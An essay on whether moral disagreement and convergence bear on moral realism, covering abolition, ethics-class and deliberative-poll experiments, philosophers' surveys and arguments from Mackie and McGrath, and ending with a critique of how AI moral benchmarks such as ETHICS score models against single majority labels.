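People sometimes change their minds about moral questions, whether over centuries and across most of the world or in a single class. If people tend to agree more as they learn and reflect more, that is some evidence that ideal judges would agree too.

### The abolition of slavery

Aristotle thought that people could acquire slaves justly, and called the art of doing so "a species of hunting or war". Many societies accepted slavery, often with the approval of their moral authorities. Over the past two centuries, every country has made it illegal, although people still practise it in many places.

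Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, regards abolition as part of a much wider trend. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Governments stopped torturing people they suspected of witchcraft. In 1804, the vice-president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over some disparaging remarks, which is hard to imagine now. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are today. Huemer calls the values behind these changes liberal in a broad sense, meaning that they favour equality and individual dignity and oppose needless violence and coercion. He argues roughly as follows:

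1. Moral opinion has moved in a liberal direction for centuries, on many issues and in nearly every country.
2. Neither genes nor culture explains this well without help from moral truth.
3. The best explanation is that people have gradually recognized that liberal values are correct.
4. So there are objective moral truths, and people can come to know some of them.

Genes change too slowly to explain the trend. The United States had segregation laws until the 1960s, and Huemer sees no reason to think that racists then started having fewer children. Culture changes fast enough, and most people today think slavery is wrong because somebody taught them so. But this doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction. The spread of industry may have made slavery less profitable, but the end of torture and votes for women would each need another explanation. Huemer thinks it would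 be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated causes had produced changes that fit together so well. To him, the pattern looks more like convergence in science. Some ancient Egyptians believed that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, but astronomers in Egypt and Japan now give the same account of its origin.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts most of the trend but denies that it is much of a coincidence. Slavery was usually a racist practice, so campaigns against slavery and racism helped each other. Countries also copied and pressured one another. Almost all of them endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but after negotiating it together at the United Nations, following a war that had affected much of the world. And many societies became richer, healthier and better educated over the same period, which could have moved their values in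 the same direction.

Hopster thinks moral argument also played a part, though it didn't need moral truths to do so. People dislike being inconsistent, so a man who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed pork may change his diet when a friend asks him what the difference is. As Hopster admits, the man could also become consistent by deciding that dog fighting is fine, so this dislike doesn't explain why people so often extended their concern to others instead of withdrawing it. His further explanation is that more people joined the argument, as former slaves and women demanded the rights that others already had.

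The timing of abolition is a problem for Huemer's argument. People had raised moral objections to slavery long before the abolitionist movement gained strength. Hopster cites a study by Nigel Pleasants, who concluded that the campaign could succeed only once the market economy offered wage labour as a workable alternative. If the discovery of a moral truth had been the main cause of abolition, we might expect it to have come sooner. A realist can reply that many people knew slavery was wrong but tolerated it while it was profitable. That is plausible, but it means that much of the convergence came from economic change rather than from moral insight, as Huemer's argument requires.

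*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* objects to a similar argument by Michael Smith on the general ground that people can converge on a view for reasons unrelated to its merits. A realist must therefore also show that they converged for the right reasons. For example, a conqueror could produce widespread agreement by executing every dissenter.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, thinks that rising wealth fits the historical record better than moral discovery does, and that the record shows change more than convergence. The World Values Survey gives some support to his point about convergence, because countries have moved further apart on most of its questions since 1981, especially those about tolerance. Forty years is short compared with the centuries Huemer has in mind, but Huemer's comparison with science would be stronger if the gap between the countries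 that changed first and the others were not growing.

### What a class or a weekend can change

Experiments can separate the effects of good arguments from those of wealth, war and social pressure a little better than historical evidence can. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some students read a ten-page article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a video about their topic.

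In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Eric Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect on purchases. This was partly because he had found that ethics professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but say they eat it about as often.

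All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so the students might have been responding to their teachers more than to the argument. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the study using assistants with varied diets, and showed factory-farm footage to only half of the discussion groups. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no difference between students who saw the footage and those who didn't. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases among the 113 students with receipts, while 226 students outside the classes bought as much as before. The effect on purchases may have been larger among students who saw the footage.

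We don't know how long such changes last, because the pandemic prevented a planned follow-up. In a similar experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues at Occidental College, economics students learned about meat's effects on health and the climate. Their meat purchases fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, but returned to roughly their old level by the end of the year.

These experiments are good evidence that a moral argument presented in an ordinary class can change what some people think and do, but weaker evidence that argument produces agreement. The students read only one side, although their teachers raised objections in discussion. In the 2023 study, most students had not answered yes to the question before the class, and afterward they were almost evenly split. A longer course that eventually persuaded everyone would also have looked like growing disagreement halfway through.

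Deliberative polls are a better test of balanced discussion. Researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together with briefings that cover both sides, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals in small groups and questioning experts with opposing views. Another 844 answered the same questions without attending. The organizers didn't ask participants to reach a consensus and kept their answers confidential, so participants had little reason to conform.

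Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of the proposals. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of them. Republicans shifted by as much as 40 percentage points on the toughest immigration proposals, and Democrats shifted as far on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The table gives all participants' average answers on the 26 proposals, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

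| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the movement in opinion had disappeared by the following summer, and the rest was no longer clearly different from the change among people who had stayed at home. By then the participants had lived through months of a bitter election campaign. Someone who thinks that good conditions lead people to agree can say that the voters were closer to those conditions in Dallas than at any time since. But if that is right, good conditions are fragile, and the agreement they produce may come as much from spending a weekend with friendly strangers as from the strength of the arguments.

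Other polls have also changed opinions. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, James Fishkin found significant changes on 72 per cent of 58 measures of policy attitudes in nine national polls. Opinions changed little or not at all when researchers gave people the information without the discussion. The form of the discussion also matters, since *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* links votes at such events to weaker gains in participants' reasoning.

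Policy opinions also depend on both factual beliefs and values. A voter who learns how thoroughly officials check refugees may become more willing to admit them without caring more about them. So the Dallas poll is better evidence that people can settle factual disagreements than that they can settle disagreements about basic values.

### Philosophers as a test of reflection

Students spent an hour on the ethics of meat, but some philosophers have spent decades on it. If reflection led people to agree, we would expect philosophers to agree more than most people about what makes acts right. A survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014 suggests that they don't. *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement* (Singh, 2020) reports that 25.9 per cent of respondents favoured theories based on duty, 23.6 per cent favoured judging acts by their consequences, 18.2 per cent favoured virtue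 ethics, which starts from good character, and 32.3 per cent gave another answer.

Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 and let respondents choose more than one answer. About 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards duty-based theories, 31 per cent towards consequentialism and 37 per cent towards virtue ethics. Respondents agreed more about metaethics, with about 62 per cent accepting or leaning towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. So most philosophers who know about this disagreement don't think it refutes realism.

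Brian Leiter, drawing on Friedrich Nietzsche, argues that there are probably no objective moral facts for philosophers to discover. His evidence is that philosophers in the Western tradition still disagree about the foundations of morality after two thousand years, even though they share many beliefs and practices and often give the same verdicts on particular cases. Scientists, by contrast, have settled many of their disputes.

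Derek Parfit replied that people have pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time. Religion once held back the natural sciences too, and they progressed rapidly once it no longer did. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who counts the full two thousand years. It is less convincing about Kantians and utilitarians, who have argued in largely secular terms for about two centuries and show no clear sign of converging. Parfit could say that two centuries is still not long, but this defence is hard to test if it can be repeated however long the disagreement lasts.

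We can also doubt that philosophers are close to ideal judges. Singh mentions an experiment in which the order of hypothetical cases affected moral philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. If something so irrelevant can influence them, their disagreement and their agreement are both weaker evidence of what perfect reflection would produce, so realists who cite philosophers' consensus that slavery was wrong should discount it too.

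Leiter's evidence is about moral theories, and there is less disagreement about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2025 study by Boespflug as evidence of clear majorities in several applied ethics debates.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

Even if much moral disagreement would survive any amount of discussion, that alone would not rule out a single correct standard. The argument against universal definitions also needs the premise that where disagreement persists, nobody's standard is correct for everyone. Philosophers have defended that premise, or something close to it, in several ways.

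Enoch (2008), *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, is a realist's survey of these arguments. It starts with two that are popular outside philosophy. The first is that neither our culture nor another is right, because it would be arrogant to say that ours is right and the other is wrong. This confuses what we should say with what is true. A visiting doctor may have good reason to be humble with village elders who believe that eggs harm unborn children, but her humility doesn't make eggs dangerous. The second is that there is no truth about whether slavery is wrong, because many ancient Greeks accepted it and we reject it. That follows only if neither we nor the Greeks are mistaken, and hardly anyone who isn't already an anti-realist would grant this.

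J. L. Mackie's argument from relativity, published in 1977, is much better. We can set it out like this:

1. Moral codes vary a great deal between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. Differences in people's ways of life explain this variation better than the idea that people are perceiving objective values, mostly very badly.
3. So there are no objective values.

Premise 2 is plausible in many cases. A planter's son who grew up in a house that slaves built and cleaned would probably have approved of slavery, and we don't need to suppose that he tried and failed to perceive a moral fact.

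Claim 3 does not follow from claim 2, because the son's upbringing would explain his belief equally well if slavery were objectively wrong. So Mackie's premises show at most what nobody disputed, that moral variation is not evidence for moral facts.

We can close the gap with a principle Gilbert Harman used against realism: we shouldn't believe in moral facts unless we need them to explain something we observe. The argument then depends mostly on this principle, and it works only if ways of life, or something else that involves no moral facts, also explain everything else about morality, including why people came to agree about slavery. Huemer and Hopster's debate therefore matters to Mackie's argument, even though it is about agreement. If wage labour and pressure between nations explain abolition, realists lose one of their main examples of moral discovery. They can still reject Harman's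 principle. Many of them think we know torture is wrong by reflecting on it, much as we know that 7 + 5 = 12, and not because its wrongness explains anything we see.

### Would moral facts be beyond our reach?

Another way to strengthen the argument is to connect moral facts with our ability to discover them.

1. If there are moral facts, people can discover them.
2. If people can discover a fact, those who investigate it in good conditions will eventually agree about it.
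3. In good conditions, people would still disagree about morality.
4. So there are no moral facts.

This argument is valid only if 3 applies to every moral question. If it applies only to some, such as whether eating meat is wrong, it follows only that those questions have no factual answer. We don't know how much disagreement would persist in good conditions, but it is very unlikely to extend to every moral question. Nearly all ethicists, for example, agree that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children.

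Realists can also reject premise 1, since they usually claim only that people can discover some moral facts. We accept that other subjects include facts nobody will ever know, such as the exact number of fish in the Thames on the day Julius Caesar died. We do expect morality to guide us, but it can still give us a good deal of guidance if we can know that slavery is wrong, even though we may never know whether utilitarianism is true.

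The argument is therefore strongest against the ambitious realist view that careful people can eventually answer every moral question. Its strength against more modest versions of realism depends on how far premise 3 extends, which the experiments on students and voters can't establish.

### Disagreement among equals

Sarah McGrath's argument from disagreement doesn't need ideal conditions. Suppose two equally good surveyors measure the same field with the same equipment and get different lengths. Until they have measured again, neither should be confident in their own figure. McGrath applies a similar idea to morality:

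1. You don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that person is mistaken than to think you are.
2. On many disputed moral questions, such as capital punishment and eating meat, you are in this position.
3. So you don't know the answers to those questions, even if your answers happen to be true.

The argument depends mainly on its first premise, which is close to conciliationism, the view that you should become much less confident when you learn that an epistemic peer disagrees with you. A peer is someone as well informed and as good at reasoning about the subject as you are. Opponents, known as steadfasters, reply that you can sometimes keep your belief because your reasons are better, even if your peer can't see this.

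Deciding who counts as a moral peer is also hard. We can check two surveyors' past measurements, but Jane can't check how often Eric has been right about morality without relying on her own moral views. If she thinks he is wrong about meat, executions and war, she may conclude that he isn't a peer. If she must set aside all her moral views, she has no obvious reason to prefer Eric's judgment about meat to that of an intelligent sadist. McGrath's argument works best between those extremes, where two people agree about most moral questions and can't explain why they differ about one.

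Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is limited. It doesn't apply to claims that almost everyone accepts, because McGrath treats a person whose view is far from everyone else's as probably not a peer. For the same reason, if philosophers mostly agree about a question in applied ethics, the majority may keep their belief. The conclusion also doesn't imply that moral knowledge is impossible, since the opposing views might change or one side might find a better argument. Richard Feldman calls the result "a kind of contingent real-world skepticism". It also leaves open whether there are moral facts, since such facts could exist even if neither side knew them.

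Some philosophers want a sceptical conclusion that covers all moral beliefs, including uncontroversial ones. They can argue that you know something only if you couldn't easily have been wrong about it. Someone who rightly condemns slavery today might have defended it if born into a slave-owning family in 1750, which suggests that even a true moral belief can be a matter of luck. But this counts against their knowledge today only if they would have used the same method to form a belief in 1750. If they would have absorbed their family's opinion then, but have now thought hard about what slaves wrote, the methods are different. It is difficult for sceptics to say what counts as the same method without assuming the answer.

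William Tolhurst went further and relied on merely possible disagreement. He argued that if you are justified in a belief, nobody could be like you in every relevant respect and believe the opposite. He thought we can imagine such a person for any moral belief, someone who knows the same non-moral facts and reasons just as well. If so, no moral belief is justified, at least as realists understand moral beliefs. A realist can answer that the imagined person lacks an ability to recognize moral truth, but then has to explain what that ability is. Tolhurst regarded his argument as inconclusive.

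### Do these arguments prove too much?

David Brink pointed out that when astronomers disagreed deeply about whether black holes exist, nobody concluded that there was no fact of the matter. Philosophers also disagree about many subjects besides morality, including free will, knowledge and the nature of numbers. In the 2014 survey, at least half of the respondents chose the same answer on only 14 of the 30 questions. If lasting disagreement among experts shows that a subject has no facts, then most of philosophy has no facts either.

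That would include metaethics. Singh puts the objection as an argument of the same form as Leiter's:

1. If experts have disagreed widely and for a long time about a subject, we can infer that it has no objective facts.
2. Experts have disagreed widely and for a long time about metaethics.
3. So there are no objective facts about metaethics.

But anti-realism is a view in metaethics. If there are no facts about metaethics, it isn't a fact that anti-realism is true. So anyone who argues for anti-realism using this first premise undermines their own conclusion.

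This objection works against anyone who infers from disagreement alone that there are no facts. It is less damaging to Mackie, whose argument also depends on what explains the disagreement. He thought that scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas people's moral codes reflect how they live. The astronomers' dispute ended when the evidence improved. And while a planter's son might accept slavery because of his way of life, it isn't obvious that anyone is a moral realist for that kind of reason. If Mackie was right about the difference, his argument doesn't extend to astronomy or metaethics. Whether he was right is an empirical question, and nobody has compared the causes of moral and philosophical disagreement in enough detail to answer it.

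Anti-realists can also accept that their conclusion extends to some other subjects. Some serious philosophers already deny that there are mathematical facts. William Alston suggested that philosophers who disagree about whether a belief is "justified" may mean different things by the word, which is much less surprising for a technical term than for "wrong". But anti-realists can't extend their conclusion to every subject and still consistently call anti-realism true.

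In *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, Sampson raises a related objection to arguments like McGrath's. Conciliationism is the view that we should give up beliefs that our peers dispute. Many excellent philosophers dispute conciliationism itself, so conciliationists should give it up too, and can't use it to show that we should give up our moral beliefs.

Conciliationists have answered in several ways. Tomas Bogardus thinks we can simply see that conciliationism is true, so anyone who denies it isn't a peer on this question. Adam Elga holds that the rule applies to every belief except belief in the rule itself. Sampson replies that philosophers also dispute both claims, so a conciliationist has no right to be confident in either.

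David Christensen's answer seems to me the best of the three. He accepts that conciliationists shouldn't currently be confident in their view, but points out that it could still be true. If it is, many of our moral beliefs are unjustified whether or not we can rationally believe conciliationism. Sampson's objection therefore shows that nobody should be confident in McGrath's conclusion on the basis of conciliationism. It doesn't give Jane any reason to be confident in her view about meat, and someone who finds both sides of the debate over conciliationism plausible should probably be a little less sure of their disputed moral views.

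### Resolving part of a disagreement

Realists claim that some moral questions have objective answers, but as Enoch points out, they don't have to claim that all of them do. Moral words may be vague. A wealthy woman who gives nothing to people in a famine has probably given too little, and most people would say she has done more than her duty if she has given away almost everything she owns. But there may be no exact percentage at which she has given enough. If one friend thinks she should give 10 per cent and another thinks 12, they could never resolve their disagreement even though neither is wrong.

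Some values may also have no common scale. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. Perhaps neither choice was better, and they weren't equally good either. If so, there could be a single correct standard of "good" that doesn't rank the student's options, even though joining the Nazis for the pay would be clearly wrong by that standard.

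Many careful thinkers hold firm and opposite views on the fiercest moral disputes, so these disputes don't look like borderline cases. Perhaps their theories keep them from noticing that a question has no definite answer. A utilitarian who adds up pleasure and pain will reach a definite answer about the student, and so will someone who ranks duties to parents above everything else, even if the question itself has none. This could be true of some disputes, but a realist who gave this explanation whenever philosophers disagreed would be left with very few moral questions that have definite answers.

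People can also agree about what to do but disagree about why. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as their topic partly because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. The philosophers they cite include Peter Singer, a utilitarian; Tom Regan, who argued that animals have rights; and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian. They mainly disagree about whether avoiding such meat is a duty or merely a good thing to do. Philosophers who care about animals are more likely to write about meat, so this isn't a random sample of expert opinion. Still, Jane and Eric could agree in a similar way. Eric might come to accept that buying bacon from a factory farm is wrong while still thinking there is nothing wrong with killing an animal that has lived well.

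Agreement on a principle's wording can hide disagreement about how to apply it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids "cruel, inhuman or degrading" punishment. Governments that endorse those words share enough to condemn a judge who orders a thief to be boiled alive, but not enough to agree on whether hanging a murderer breaks the rule.

People who can't agree on a moral question may still agree on a procedure for deciding what to do. Citizens who disagree about euthanasia can accept a referendum on it and obey the resulting law. Some political philosophers think this kind of agreement is a condition of legitimate rule, because a government may use force only on principles that all its citizens could reasonably accept. But a procedure doesn't settle the moral question, and people accept one only while they think that losing would be tolerable. A doctor who believes that euthanasia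 is murder may obey a law that lets other doctors perform it, then resign when the hospital tells her to do it herself.

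## How AI tests score moral answers against one correct label

Researchers who test an AI system on moral questions have to score its answers even when people disagree about which answers are right. Usually they choose one answer to each question in advance to count as correct, then count how often the system gives it.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 studies of the moral competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts on cases. In 52, researchers compared the verdicts with a reference answer, which came from sources ranging from online workers to experts. In 28, they checked whether a model judged similar cases alike. Only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, meaning within an acceptable range, whether or not they matched a particular answer.

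Researchers call the reference answer the ground-truth label. The label "dog" is obvious for a photograph of a dog, but choosing a label for a moral question requires several decisions, most of which depend on values.

### Five steps from a moral term to a score

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, one of the most cited moral tests, which has more than 130,000 examples. Dan Hendrycks later led the work on the ten-ability definition of AGI. The team built ETHICS in five steps that most such tests share.

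Building the ETHICS benchmark required choosing which moral concepts to measure (justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality) and a task to represent each. For well-being, a concept taken from utilitarianism, a model must say which of two situations is more pleasant. Someone who thinks friendship has value apart from the pleasure it brings would have chosen a different task. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, object that utilitarians needn't care only about pleasure. They add that the duty questions require models to follow rules that supporters of any major moral theory could accept.

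Many test-makers say less about their terms. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), found that only about half of the papers discussed whether the test measured what it was supposed to. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the same review found that more than half of the benchmarks relied on a contested definition or none. Almost any definition of a word like "moral" will be contested, but test-makers can at least state which one they chose.

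The second step is to write scenarios. Hendrycks and colleagues asked online workers to write pairs of short stories in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one but not the other. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment because they wanted clear-cut cases. Breaking into a building counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. Test-makers decide which moral questions matter enough to include and which facts about a case to mention. A writer who describes how a dinner tasted but not how the pig lived has made a moral judgment about what is relevant. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost every study gave models scenarios with the relevant facts already picked out. They compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then testing it on the rest.

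Third, somebody has to judge the scenarios, and choosing the judges means choosing whose values count. The judges for ETHICS were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. When they ranked situations by pleasantness, they had to answer as a typical American would. Their judgments also appear in MMLU, a widely used test of general ability that borrowed ETHICS's questions about right and wrong. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) asks "moral according to whom?" and doubts that so few people labelling the data could tell us about a general moral faculty.

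The fourth step reduces many judgments to one label. For ETHICS, several workers relabelled each short story, and the researchers threw out stories with low agreement. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer behaved badly, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. A separate, unlabelled set contains about 1,000 stories on which voters were divided.

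These rules treat minority opinions as mistakes and divisive questions as defective. But disagreement between annotators is partly systematic. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes a model that learned how individual annotators judge moral texts, which it couldn't have done if they had disagreed at random. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, warn that majority labels hide similar disagreement about which values lie behind an argument.

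Finally, the researchers count how many of the model's answers match the labels, and the scoring rule can greatly change the result. In the commonsense part of ETHICS, each story counts separately, so a model that guesses scores 50 per cent. In the justice part, a model scores only when it gets every example in a group right, so guessing earns about 6 per cent. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right on each of four examples would get all four right only 66 per cent of the time. Counting matches also gives every mistake the same weight, so a model loses no more for approving of a brutal assault than for approving of a petty theft.

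### When people split 60 to 40

Suppose a test has 100 questions. On each one, 60 per cent of the population gives one verdict and 40 per cent gives the other, and the test-makers use the majority verdict as the label. A model that always gives the majority verdict scores 100 per cent. People score 60 per cent on average, and someone who is always in the minority scores zero.

The model's score of 100 per cent measures how well it predicts the majority verdict in that population, a real skill that a diplomat or a novelist might want. But the score doesn't show that the model is morally better than the people who scored 60, because they lost marks only for disagreeing with the majority. If the majority is right about only half of the questions, so is the model, and it still scores 100 per cent. The labels record what most people in one population accept, and we would need a separate argument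 to show that this is the correct standard.

The score also doesn't show that the model can apply a moral theory. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish predicting a population's judgments from deriving a verdict from a theory's principles, and argue that researchers often test the first but report their results as evidence of the second. A model that perfectly applied a strict Kantian rule against lying would lose marks on every lie told out of kindness that most people forgive.

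A model that always sides with the majority can match people's answers more often than another person would. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, the model agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time, whereas two randomly chosen people agree only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Suppose a second model answers each question many times and gives the two verdicts in the same proportions as the population. It scores 60 per cent against the majority label. If we measured the gap between a model's split and the population's, the second model would have a gap of zero and the first would have a gap of 40 percentage points. So the two scoring rules rank the models in opposite orders.

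Test-makers don't know what the whole population thinks. If they ask three people drawn at random and use the majority answer as the label, it will match the population's majority view only about 65 per cent of the time. The other 35 per cent of labels will give the minority view. With 101 people, the label would match about 98 per cent of the time, but few researchers can afford 101 judgments on every question.

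*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from Reddit with repeated answers from ten language models. When nearly everyone agreed, the models' answers were close to people's. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by an average of about 34 percentage points. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". A test with one label per dilemma could not have detected this problem. Reddit users are not a random sample of humanity, however, and newer models may behave differently.

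A label that names one option also can't represent people who can't decide. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how people and models choose between patients who need a transplant. It finds that training a model on a small number of human decisions makes the model express indecision more often, but not reliably in the same cases as people.

### How closely annotators agree

Researchers often report agreement between annotators as a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

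κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two people who choose between two options by tossing coins agree half the time. If two people judging the same cases agree 65 per cent of the time, kappa is (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.30, which means they reached 30 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

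In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) asked three annotators about 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a close friend and colleague bullying students, and must either report the friend or stay silent. Annotators said which option would be better for the person described, here the bully, and which the teacher should choose. They answered the second question twice, before and after reading about a bad consequence of each option.

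| Question | Agreement between pairs | Kappa for all three | Dilemmas with a 2–1 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option benefits the person described? | 94–98% | 0.92 | 6 |
| What should someone do? (before reading consequences) | 65–68% | 0.32 | 51 |
| What should someone do? (after reading consequences) | 66–69% | 0.36 | 48 |

The last column follows from the agreement between pairs, since three people choosing between two options must either all agree or split two to one. The annotators clearly understood the stories, because they almost always agreed about who would benefit. They disagreed much more about what to do, and learning the consequences barely reduced the disagreement. Three people who read a few sentences and didn't discuss them tell us little about radical disagreement, but their answers do show why majority labels need caution. A majority vote among three people always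 produces a label, and the finished test doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or 2–1. When asked what to do after reading the consequences, the annotators would average only 84 per cent if scored against their own majority labels.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test based on professional codes of ethics, annotators using one scale of task quality chose the same point on it 98 per cent of the time. Even the pair who agreed least gave matching ratings in about 95 per cent of cases, but kappa was 0.000 because it discounts agreement expected by chance, which is very high when almost all ratings are the same. Readers therefore need both kappa and the percentage agreement.

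### Combining judgments can produce a contradiction

Snoswell and colleagues doubt that any method could turn a group's judgments into moral ground truth, except in extreme cases. One reason is that different methods give different results. If three people find an act barely acceptable and two find it monstrous, a majority vote approves it, but averaging the strength of their views may condemn it.

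Majority verdicts can also contradict one another even when every judge is consistent. Suppose Ann tells her sister that she will "probably" help her move house, then goes to a concert instead. Three judges agree that Ann did wrong if and only if she made a promise and the concert was a poor excuse.

| | Did Ann make a promise? | Was the concert a poor excuse? | Did she do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
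| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority label | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that matches all three labels scores 100 per cent, but its answers together mean that Ann broke a promise without a good excuse and did nothing wrong, which none of the judges believes. A model that gave Judge 1's answers, which are consistent, would score 67 per cent.

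### Doubtful labels in ETHICS

ETHICS includes only questions on which people agree, to try to avoid such problems. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin checked how well this worked by relabelling 100 random examples from each of the three parts based on moral theories. They disagreed with the original labels on 19 per cent of the utilitarian pairs. They also thought that 17 per cent of the utilitarian questions and 8 per cent of the questions about duty needed more context. A model could answer another 18 per cent of the questions about duty without any ethics, because an excuse was physically impossible.

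The 19 per cent applies only to the utilitarian part of ETHICS, which covers judgments about which of two situations is more pleasant. Since the sample was 100 pairs, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 11 to 27 per cent. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin suggest that their training as philosophers makes their labels more expert than those of online workers. That is a fair claim about duties and virtues, but it is hard to see why philosophers would know better than others what a typical American finds pleasant. So the result shows that many of these labels are uncertain, not that the original annotators were wrong. The two philosophers would score about 81 per cent on this part of the test, so if a model scored 95 per cent, we would have to decide whether it was better than they were or just closer to the annotators.

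### The same verdict for different reasons

Matching a label also shows little about why a model chose it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models rejudge 500 selected examples from ETHICS and, for many of them, choose reasons from a list. Three people judged each example, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time.

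The models' reasons matched people's much less well. In one example, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected this excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the questions about duty, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 per cent), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time.

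When annotators could name several moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides named by the number either side named. The overlap between people and models was 0.35 for commonsense morality and 0.24 for duty, compared with 0.42 and 0.27 between one person and another. People who agree that an act is wrong often disagree about why, and models differ from people only somewhat more than people differ from one another. The models' consistent preference for certain reasons is stronger evidence of a difference, although the reasons they stated may not be what produced their verdicts.

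One example asks whether a man who sold a customer a nice truck deserves to have the customer advertise him well. All three annotators thought this was a reasonable expectation. The three leading models answered that it wasn't and were marked wrong, although plenty of people would say the man deserves only the price of the truck. All the annotators in this study came from a broadly Central European background, and Machidon and colleagues call the majority label a practical point of comparison, not moral truth.

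### Is a benchmark for ethics impossible?

LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that nobody could build a test of whether a system's decisions are morally correct. The 2025 version of their paper contains several arguments, and only some of them depend on doubts about moral realism. The one that does goes roughly like this:

1. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct answers.
2. So a benchmark for ethics needs morally correct answers.
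3. There are morally correct answers only if moral realism is true.
4. Whether moral realism is true is disputed.
5. So researchers are not entitled to assume that a benchmark can measure ethics.

Claim 5 is much weaker than the claim that such a benchmark is impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni say that it would be impossible if realism were false, but they don't argue that realism is false. A realist can accept every step of the argument and reply that researchers can defend the assumption because there are good arguments for realism.

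Claim 3 is also open to doubt. A relativist who thinks that moral claims are true by the standards of a society could write an answer key for that society. LaCroix and Luccioni consider a similar objection, that a computer can learn to recognize pictures of unicorns though unicorns don't exist. They reply that this works because people agree about what counts as a unicorn, and that a test of social conventions would measure something other than what people mean by "ethics". This is a good reply to a company that advertises its product as ethical after such a test. It is less convincing against researchers who say they are testing conventions. LaCroix and Luccioni would also prefer people to speak of values instead of ethics.

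Their argument about opinions doesn't depend on doubts about realism. The Moral Machine data, for example, record what players wanted a self-driving car to do, but it doesn't follow that the car should do it. Realists have particular reason to accept this, because they think moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But the argument shows only that opinions are an indirect measure of moral truth, as body temperature is of infection.

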